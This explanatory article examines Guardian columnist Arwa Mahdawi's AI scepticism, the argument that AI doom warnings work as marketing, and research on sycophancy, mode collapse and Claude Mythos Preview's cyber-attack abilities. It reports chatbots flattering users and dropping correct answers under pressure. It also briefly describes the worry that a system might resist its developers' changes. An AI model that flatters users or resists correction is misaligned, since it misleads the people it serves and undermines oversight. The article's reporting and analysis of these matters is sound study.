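# Arwa Mahdawi on AI hype and tech leaders' warnings of doom

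## Who Arwa Mahdawi is and what she has written about AI

Arwa Mahdawi is a New York-based columnist for the British newspaper the Guardian. She writes short, mostly comic opinion pieces about politics, feminism and popular culture. She occasionally writes about artificial intelligence (AI), and is usually sceptical of both the products and the people selling them. These columns are part of a wider debate about how much AI can do, whether it could one day endanger humanity, and whether companies benefit from warning of this danger. Much of that debate is about AI hype, or claims about AI's abilities, benefits or importance that go beyond the evidence.

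### Columnist and brand strategist

Mahdawi also works in marketing. Common Dreams' *Arwa Mahdawi*, the author note on a progressive American news site, describes her as a "Guardian columnist and brand strategist", someone who advises companies on how to present themselves and what to promise their customers. The World's *Arwa Mahdawi*, a similar note from an American radio programme, lists marketing and technology among her subjects, along with pop culture, race and women's issues. Hachette UK's *Arwa Mahdawi*, a publisher's note, calls her a business consultant and credits her with Rent-A-Minority, a satirical website that posed as an "Uber for diversity". The satire depends on her close imitation of start-up sales talk.

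She has also written columns for the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body. One discussed a proposed European Union directive on green claims, which would require companies to support those claims with evidence. Her complaint about AI firms is much the same as the one behind the directive, that companies claim more for their products than they can prove. This background probably helps her recognise a sales pitch, but it doesn't equip her to judge how well a language model works, and none of these author notes mentions technical training.

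An August 2026 column gives a fair idea of how Mahdawi treats sales claims outside AI, which is useful background for discussing AI companies and their warnings. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who sells longevity products, and his girlfriend Kate Tolo were collecting menstrual blood and cycle data in the name of women's health. *Arwa Mahdawi*, a profile on the media directory Journalist.net that summarises her recent work, reports that she agreed medicine has neglected women's health. She then pointed out that neither Johnson nor Tolo is a highly credentialed medical researcher, and that their company sells supplements and has women's health products on the way. She allowed that the project could address a real problem and also be a marketing opportunity.

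### The columns on technology

AI is a small part of what Mahdawi writes about. The Journalist.net profile lists 26 Guardian columns from June to August 2026, and four of them (about 15%) touch on AI. Only two are mainly about it. Of the other two, the column on Pope Leo XIV is as much about Donald Trump and the wars in Gaza and Iran, and the one on parenting with chatbots ends with a round-up of unrelated news. All four appeared in June. The ten columns from July and August cover other subjects, such as creatine, a new Ali G film and Pete Hegseth's campaign against beards. The profile draws on public sources and may have missed some columns, so this share is rough.

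Her technology columns, in order of date:

- 2019: FaceApp, a phone app whose ageing filter became a craze that July.
- 2019: the Domino's "pizza checker", a camera with image-recognition software that inspects pizzas before they go out to customers.
- 12 January 2024: *What is going on with ChatGPT?*, on complaints that OpenAI's chatbot had turned lazy.
- 2024: the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that lays apps over the wearer's view of the room.
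- 2024: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation.
- 2024: the quarrel at National Novel Writing Month, an American writing charity, over whether it is snobbish to condemn novelists who use AI.
- 6 August 2025: *Meet the AI vegans*, on people who refuse to use generative AI.
- 2026: the privacy of what people tell chatbots.
- 2 June 2026: *How will AI sycophancy change us?*, on chatbots that flatter their users.
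- June 2026: *Thank God for Pope Leo*, which praises the pope partly for his encyclical on AI.
- June 2026: *Momfluencers are co-parenting with AI*, on mothers who promote chatbots as household help.
- June 2026: *The curious case of Elias Thorne*, on a character who keeps turning up in stories that chatbots write.

The list may be incomplete, particularly for 2023 and for the months after August 2026. Judging by the columns listed, Mahdawi came to AI through writing about cameras and personal data, three years before ChatGPT existed. She nearly always starts from a product or a news story that readers will have come across, as in *Meet the AI vegans*. The encyclopedia entry *AI veganism* cites that column next to an essay David Joyner had published in The Conversation eight days earlier, which compared refusing AI with veganism. None of the twelve columns has human extinction as its main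 subject.

### Reading a comic column as evidence

Arwa Mahdawi's newspaper columns have room for only a handful of examples, and as a comic columnist she picks funny ones, so her columns can establish only that something happened or that somebody said something. The Guardian's *How will AI sycophancy change us?* opens with Aaron Levie, a co-founder of the cloud company Box, who had written that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis". A reader can safely conclude that Levie wrote this, but testing whether chief executives misjudge AI more than their staff do would require questioning both groups and comparing their answers with what the systems achieved in use.

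Mahdawi's columns also can't establish rates or trends. Columnists write about AI systems that wreck a company's data, not ones that work, so even a large number of such stories doesn't give a failure rate. When she cites research, as she does with Elias Thorne, her claim is only as strong as that research, and readers who want to judge the claim have to check the research themselves. Her columns can also become outdated. A complaint about ChatGPT in January 2024 may have been fair then and wrong a year later.

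A hostile reader can easily quote Mahdawi's jokes as if she meant them. *What is going on with ChatGPT?* contains both a joke and factual claims, and Slashdot's *What is Going On With ChatGPT?* (2024), a discussion page on a technology news site, preserves the relevant passage. Mahdawi runs through theories of why the chatbot has stopped finishing its tasks, beginning with what she calls "the least likely but most entertaining explanation", which is that ChatGPT has become conscious, resents its menial work and is "quiet quitting", office slang for doing the bare minimum. She also states as fact that users were complaining that the chatbot refused tasks or stopped halfway, and that OpenAI had replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and was looking into the problem. She would owe readers a correction if OpenAI had never made that reply, but not if ChatGPT has no inner life.

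### The dispute she enters

People who worry about AI have for years belonged to two traditions, with less overlap than an outsider might expect. One of them, AI ethics, combines research and campaigning on bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power. A typical case is police making arrests based on a face-recognition system that misidentifies Black people more often than white people. Campaigners in AI ethics concentrate on present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, for example to privacy, work, artists' income or the environment.

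AI safety is the tradition centred on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing severe harm. Its researchers ask, for instance, what would happen if a system pursued a goal its developers never intended and resisted their attempts to change it. The worry is greatest with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, since people might be unable to outwit or stop it. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would also count, even if everybody survived.

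The traditions overlap. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate, harms some people now. AI safety researchers also study it as a small example of a system learning to please people when its makers wanted it to be right. Mahdawi moves between the traditions in her columns without saying so.

Another group thinks both traditions worry too much. In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Garrison Lovely calls its members AI boosters and names the investor Marc Andreessen as one of them. Boosters agree with AI safety people that machines as able as humans are possible, but they expect a golden age from them and fear that regulators will stop the technology before it can develop. In Lovely's account, both the boosters and the people most afraid of AI expect it to become very capable, and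 a sceptic like Mahdawi disagrees with both on that point.

The quarrel became front-page news on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo, the technology news site, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and industry leaders had signed. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, also signed, and neither ran an AI company.

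The statement commits its signatories to very little. It gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't describe how it might happen, and proposes no law. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. It also doesn't ask anyone to care less about bias or surveillance. It is still the best-known piece of doom rhetoric, which here means public talk, mainly by people in the AI industry, of AI causing catastrophe or extinction. Many readers were struck that the heads of AI companies were asking the world to guard against something they were themselves trying to build.

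Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected the same day. They noted that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year, with 10 Downing Street invoking it and a White House strategy document mentioning it. Drawing on the history of technology, they argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. This shifts the focus to what those people can already do with AI. Heer (2026) made a similar argument in *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an October 2026 column in the American magazine The Nation. He told readers to "never mind some future apocalypse" because people were already using AI in war to cause enormous suffering.

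Mahdawi's newspaper, the Guardian, publishes several views on AI. In June 2026 its topic page *AI (artificial intelligence)*, which had about 5,279 items, listed her Elias Thorne column directly above an article by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. Mahdawi wrote about model collapse, a loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of AI models. Russell asked whether it would take a disaster on the scale of Chornobyl before governments regulated AI, and warned of systems that lead to cyber weapons of mass destruction. Both could be right, because a model that gives every lighthouse keeper the same name may still be very good at finding holes in software. A reader deciding how far to trust either writer therefore has to consider the particular ability in question.

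### Three claims

Critics of the AI industry tend to treat three separate claims as one, though evidence for one claim may not support the others.

The simplest claim about AI hype is that companies and their admirers oversell what AI can do. One can test this by comparing what a company said about a system with what the system did at the time on the tasks in question. Mahdawi makes the claim herself in her column on sycophancy, where she writes that executives "grossly overestimate what the technology can do" and that the industry is rushing out "overhyped AI solutions" without proper testing.

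The marketing claim is that doom rhetoric serves AI companies by making their products seem powerful and important. This is a claim about the warnings' effect, and the warnings could still be sincere or correct. Burglar alarm companies benefit from talk about burglary, even though burglary is a real risk. Some critics go further and say that AI companies warn of catastrophe in order to sell their products, which would require separate evidence of motive.

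The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Gizmodo put it plainly in 2023, saying that the AI industry wants people to focus on extinction because time spent on hypothetical problems is time not spent on real ones, though it conceded that the hypothetical problem is worth considering. The claim needs evidence about where attention, money and lawmaking went, and whether present harms got less of them than they otherwise would have. It could be true or false whether or not the danger of extinction is real.

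The three claims are compatible. If AI is much weaker than its makers say, warnings that it may soon overpower humanity also look exaggerated, which is one reason people so often make the claims together. But AI can do harm now even if it works badly. A hiring program, for example, harms applicants when it sorts them badly. Mahdawi plainly thinks that AI is oversold, and several of her columns are about present harms. She does not appear to have stated the marketing claim or the distraction claim outright in any column, so the full argument for those has to come from other writers.

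## Her doubts about what AI can do

Arwa Mahdawi usually describes a machine doing something badly and leaves readers to conclude that AI is weak, rather than arguing it outright. In her 2024 column on the Apple Vision Pro, she contrasts the fear of a robot takeover with an automated phone line. The joke is easy to recognise, but it is thin evidence, because many phone lines at the time used fixed menus and old speech-recognition software, so a bad one showed little about the best AI systems of 2024.

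A joke like this can express several doubts at once. The product may fail at simple tasks, its makers may exaggerate what it can do, and even the best future systems may fall far short of what people hope or fear. These doubts are easy to confuse but distinct. A company can oversell a product that works well, and a system that fails at an easy task this year may manage it next year.

Mahdawi says plainly that AI products fail at simple tasks. The complaints about a lazy ChatGPT in her January 2024 column seem to have been fair. About three and a half weeks later, on 5 February, Nagpaul (2024) reported in Fortune, in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, that OpenAI's chief executive considered the problem largely fixed. Altman's word isn't a measurement, but it amounts to an admission that something had needed fixing. However, the fault reveals little about how able the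 model was, because a chatbot that writes half a program and tells the user to fill in the rest could probably have written the other half.

She says just as plainly that people exaggerate what AI can do. Her June 2026 column on sycophancy complains about overhyped products and describes a near-religious reverence for AI among elites. According to the summary in the Journalist.net profile *Arwa Mahdawi*, she connects this reverence with ambitions for a transhuman or posthuman future, in which people merge with machines or give way to them. The reverence is poor evidence about the machines, though, because people can also revere something that works.

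She doesn't appear to say anywhere that AI has very limited potential. She comes closest in the Elias Thorne column, whose headline mentions "AI inbreeding", a term that suggests each generation is weaker than the last.

### Elias and the lighthouse

The character Elias Thorne has spread from chatbots' stories to self-published books and online videos. The figures in Mahdawi's column about him come from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), two researchers at Cornell University. They sent each of five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times to each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. This produced 20,000 stories, totalling 12.8 million words, for about $180.

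They then used another model to pick out the characters' first names, settings and jobs, and a statistical test to find the smallest group of words that dominated the stories. The group had 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Anthropic's Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the 11 words. Mahdawi's column gives the impression that they contained all 11, which would be far stranger. The mistake is easy to make from the paper's abstract, where the 11 words occur "in 88.3% of generated stories". Hamilton and Mimno also counted only first names, so they have a figure for Elias but not for Elias Thorne.

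It is harder to explain where the words come from. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across billions of documents. In post-training, developers show it good answers to requests, then adjust it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for lighthouses. They also searched 2,700 recent novels. The table gives uses per million words.

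| Word | Stories by the four models | Recent novels | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

At the novelists' rate, 12.8 million words would contain "Elias" about 35 times, but the models used it about 31,000 times. The number of such stories in the training data doesn't explain this either, since only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. Their share rose in the later steps, though, from 3.0% of the stories among the example answers to 8.0% where the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 10.9% in the final step, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well.

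So preference training probably amplifies a small number of lighthouse stories. Many of the other stories in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training favors the lighthouse stories because models learn to avoid both and fall back on the safest stories left. They didn't test this, but one way would be to train two copies of a model, one without the lighthouse stories, and count how often Elias appears in each copy's writing. The profile's summary of Mahdawi's column presents their explanation as likely and adds models learning from each other as a further cause.

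The sameness is real, and asking for something more specific may not fix it, because Hamilton and Mimno noticed similar behaviour with more complex prompts. They tested small, cheap models but observed the same pattern in larger ones from the same families. Still, a model that tends to write one story when asked for any story may be able to write many others. Hamilton and Mimno call the problem mode collapse, meaning that a model mostly produces a few of the many outputs it could produce. Mahdawi links it to model collapse, which has a similar name but a different cause.

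### Model collapse

Mode collapse can happen while developers train a single model, whereas model collapse takes several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. A bell curve can stand in for the language model to show how model collapse works.

A bell curve of people's heights is centred on 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its variance, the average squared distance from the centre, is 100. We draw 100 heights at random from this curve, discard the curve, and fit a new one to the sample by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. The new centre is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from that average. We then draw 100 heights from the new curve and repeat the process.

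Each new curve tends to be slightly too narrow because a sample's own average fits the sample better than the true centre does, which makes the squared distances a little too small. With n draws, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the previous one, which here is 99/100. This 1% loss compounds, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

Most runs end up narrower than that, because a few unusually wide ones pull the average up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left, and the standard deviation has shrunk from 10 cm to less than 4 cm. Very tall people are among the first to disappear. About one person in 740 on the original curve is over two metres, so a sample of 100 usually contains nobody that tall, and the next curve is fitted without them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et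 al., 2024) reports a similar loss of rare material in language models.

The example depends on throwing the original data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Language models got worse when synthetic text replaced the real text, but avoided collapse when it was added to the real text. The same held for models that generate images and molecular structures. The researchers also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error keeps growing with each generation if the data is replaced but stays below a fixed limit if it accumulates.

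In practice, AI-generated text tends to add to existing human writing rather than replace it, although human writing does get harder to find among newer web pages. Developers can also filter synthetic data, for instance by keeping only computer programs that pass their tests. Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect AI in general to decline, though it does give developers a reason to choose their training data carefully.

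### How chatbots learn to flatter

Sycophancy, like the lighthouse stories, comes in large part from preference training. In the usual method, a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model will score those answers higher, and the training will make the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

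Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this in five chatbots in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one test, they asked a factual question and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another, suggesting a wrong answer along with the question lowered the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 by as much as 27%. In about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred.

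All these chatbots are now obsolete, but the problem has persisted. Mahdawi wrote about OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to that model within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This helped weaken the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

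Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 newer models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers more highly and were more eager to use it again, which gives companies a reason to leave some of the flattery in.

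Mahdawi uses sycophancy to help explain why executives overrate AI. The experiments support part of this, since a chatbot that praises a chief executive's plan may well make him more confident in it. None of these studies tested whether the praise also makes him overrate chatbots. He might overrate them because of a sales demonstration or fear of what his competitors are doing. In the "Are you sure?" test, chatbots abandoned correct answers, so they were unreliable even on questions they could answer.

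### The doubts at the end of 2026

The idea that AI's abilities have a low limit has held up worst. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard for any computer. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

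Both proofs also exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checker rejects a false step however well the model presents it, so flattery and salesmanship don't help. The proofs make it hard to argue that models can only shuffle what people have already written, or that inbreeding has stopped them from improving. Anyone who judged how far AI could go by the phone line would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

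Most office work has no such checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for a company that hopes to have AI check AI. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, so its results may not apply to, say, an insurance office.

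The doubt about simple tasks still holds in a narrower form, as a doubt about consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Google's Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time on each of five independent tries, for example, gets all five right only about 86% of the time.

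Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how unreliable it can be. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with those than with text. The researchers made the exam deliberately hard by building it from questions that some model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. But the results do show the kind of failure Mahdawi likes to write about, in which a very capable system gets something wrong that a child would get right.

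She is also still right to suspect exaggeration, but each claim has to be judged separately. In 2024 a prediction that AI would soon prove famous conjectures would have sounded like hype to many people, and it came true. But even accurate test scores can mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A chief executive who compared them only on the index would expect similar work from both. If he also dismissed his analysts because the scores were so high, he would be making the mistake Mahdawi describes.

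## The argument that warnings of doom work as marketing

In *Meet the AI vegans*, her August 2025 column, Mahdawi writes that the people who profit from AI keep telling everyone else that they will fall behind without it. Her example is Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, which sells glasses with a built-in AI assistant. A week before the column appeared, he told investors that people without such glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage".

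This is selling by fear of missing out, a tactic much older than AI. Customers who believe Zuckerberg have a reason to buy the glasses, but the belief that AI could wipe out humanity gives them none, since the glasses offer no protection against that. If fear of extinction sells anything, the buyers are more likely to be investors who want a share of a hugely powerful technology, or governments that want it before their rivals do. Mahdawi's passage is therefore evidence that AI companies sell by fear, but it doesn't show that warnings of doom sell AI.

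Mahdawi's *The latest billionaire trend?* (2024), a February Guardian column on survival bunkers, describes Zuckerberg's 5,000-square-foot underground shelter in Hawaii and another mogul's island fortress with a flammable moat. The disasters she has in mind include Gaza and the erosion of international law. If anything, the bunkers count slightly against the idea that tech billionaires talk of catastrophe only for effect, since someone who builds one probably thinks he might need it. But a bunker costs Zuckerberg so little of his fortune that he could build one without thinking a catastrophe very likely.

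### The full argument

Mahdawi doesn't argue that warnings of doom work as marketing, but other writers do. One wrote in the Guardian in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, that tech doomerism is a form of advertising. O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, described technology "prophets" who present godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had named a related habit "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its product but replaces the hope with dread.

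Put as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who warns that a machine could end humanity implies that the machine is extremely powerful, or soon will be.
2. Investors and governments give money and influence to people who seem to control something that powerful.
3. AI companies know this, and it's why they warn.
4. The rest of us should therefore believe the warnings less.

The first step is mostly right. A carmaker that recalls cars for faulty brakes admits to bad work, whereas a company that fears its AI will outwit everybody is praising its own product. However, extinction warnings are usually about future systems, and customers buy present ones. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer letters learns nothing useful from hearing that a later model might escape its makers, and may well prefer a supplier who doesn't mention it. Investors buy a share of future profits, so the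 praise matters more to them.

There is decent evidence that warnings bring influence. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, described how talk of superintelligence had reached Congress and the United Nations and begun to shape policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A licence that only a large company could afford would protect OpenAI from competitors, and this is probably the most concrete way a warning could benefit a company financially. But Altman also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was warning in order to get regulated, but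 it also gives critics a reason to doubt how worried the company was.

The evidence that warnings bring in money is weaker. A critic of the industry told Salon (2026) that AI is the biggest technology bubble ever because its promoters promise to replace labour. Investors can find that promise attractive without any mention of extinction. Altman also often sells AI with pure optimism. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the thesis of one of his most widely read essays as "AI is all upside". Nobody appears to have tested the effect on investors by showing two groups the same pitch, with an extinction warning added for one group, and comparing what they would pay.

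Warnings can also harm a company. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint. Altman called for a calmer debate, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it. Some of the industry's most prominent investors plainly think doom rhetoric is bad for business, since they would have no reason to fight it this hard if they saw it as free advertising. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. The Week's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ obsession* reported that Peter Thiel said the biblical Antichrist would be someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants to stop anyone building machines as intelligent as people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave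 the public its closest look yet*, describes the same theory as being about a regulator of technology and climate.

### Cynics or believers

The third step is about motive, which outsiders can rarely see. OpenAI's founding illustrates the difficulty. In an interview in Griffith Review's *Age of the tech empires*, the journalist Karen Hao discussed how worried Elon Musk was when Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. She called Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others the next year, a "very strategic, politician-like character". In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. The email was private, so Altman wasn't advertising to the public, but he was writing to a rich man whose fears he knew and whose money he wanted.

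Critics disagree about whether tech leaders believe their own claims about AI, and sometimes a single critic gives both answers. Webworm's *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem* suggests that "superintelligence" may be a nonsense word to "juice up the market", then says a few lines later that the world's tech leaders "have got religion". Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* attributes both the hype and the alarm to a sincere wish to create a god and tame it. The computer scientist Cal Newport also leans towards this view. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he calls AI leaders "far too weird" for anyone to expect reasonable behaviour from them.

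A person can believe in a danger and also enjoy what the belief does for his company, so these accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but they do predict different behaviour. A cynic should stop warning once the warnings hurt sales, while a believer should carry on. By March 2026 much of the public alarm had gone. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Several AI leaders then softened their tone, particularly about jobs. Newport's *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* attributed this mostly to "PR damage control".

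That fits the cynical account fairly well, although a man whose house has been firebombed has other reasons to want calmer talk. It is also a problem for the marketing claim. If companies now reassure people because fear was damaging them, fear can't have been such good publicity, at least by 2026. Critics could answer that alarm worked while the companies were raising their first billions and stopped working once they needed ordinary customers. That's a reasonable answer, and it could be checked against the dates of the warnings and the investments. But if a critic counts both alarm and reassurance as marketing, whatever the dates, no evidence could prove the claim wrong.

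### How much a warning should count

A warning can be good for business and still be true, even if a company gives it purely to impress investors. Altman or Amodei might also be sincere and wrong, as sincere people have been about other catastrophes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists several predicted catastrophes that never came, including nuclear annihilation and starvation from overpopulation, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

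Self-interest does affect how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks, before hearing a warning, that there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. How much the warning should raise that estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Company that gains by warning | Person who pays a price to warn |
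|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a warning if it isn't | 60% | 5% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.33 | 8 |
| Reader's belief before | 10% | 10% |
| Reader's belief after | about 13% | about 47% |

Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 contain the danger. The company warns in 80 of those, and also in 540 of the 900 safe worlds because warning is good for business, so about 13% of its 620 warnings are right. The person who loses something by speaking warns in 40 of the dangerous worlds and only 45 of the safe ones, so about 47% of those warnings are right. That person is eight times as likely to warn in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so the warning moves the reader's odds of danger from 1:9 to 8:9, which is the same 47%.

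Self-interest thus pulls the ratio towards 1, where a warning is no evidence either way and the reader stays at 10%. To go below 10% because a company warned him, he would have to think that companies warn *more* when there is no danger. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, so perhaps a company with a dangerous AI would also keep quiet, and only one with a dull AI would call it dangerous. But the tobacco case can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies normally hide the harm their products do, one that admits to it is speaking against its own interest, and its warning should count for more. Which conclusion is right depends largely on whether alarm helps or hurts AI companies, and the evidence on that is mixed.

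Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views independently. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise a reader's estimate from 10% to about 88%. If the second speaker was repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 47%, where the first warning left it. Many of the people who signed the extinction statement had read the same books and talked to one another for years, so their 350 signatures are much weaker evidence than 350 independent warnings.

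### Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can yet check a warning of extinction, but outsiders have been able to check some smaller warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

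In April 2026, Anthropic, run by former OpenAI research leader Dario Amodei, did something similar. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model generally because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix holes in their own software.

After the announcement, CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026) repeated the old charge, telling readers to be wary of any company that makes harmful software and wins praise for fixing the harm. Anthropic also had a practical reason to hold the model back. *AI #162: Visions of Mythos*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI, quotes the company's statement that Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and that it was working on efficiency before any general release. If Anthropic couldn't yet afford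 to sell the model widely, it would lose little by calling it too dangerous to release.

Whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said is a separate question, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

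Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It split hacking into finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw. It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, to a level that models would have reached about seven months later, around November 2026, at the earlier pace. It concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

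Anthropic's results on the Firefox web browser illustrate how much better Mythos is than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. A security company called AISLE objected that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws as Mythos. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it has its own interest in playing down Mythos.

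Mythos brought Anthropic political benefits, but a company that convinces officials its product is dangerous may also lead them to restrict it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #165*, thought that Anthropic and the White House were starting to get along again "thanks in part to Mythos". But Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access, apparently because it feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), pointing to the documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, later suggested that Anthropic could release that model without the government blocking it partly because it is much worse at hacking than Mythos 5.

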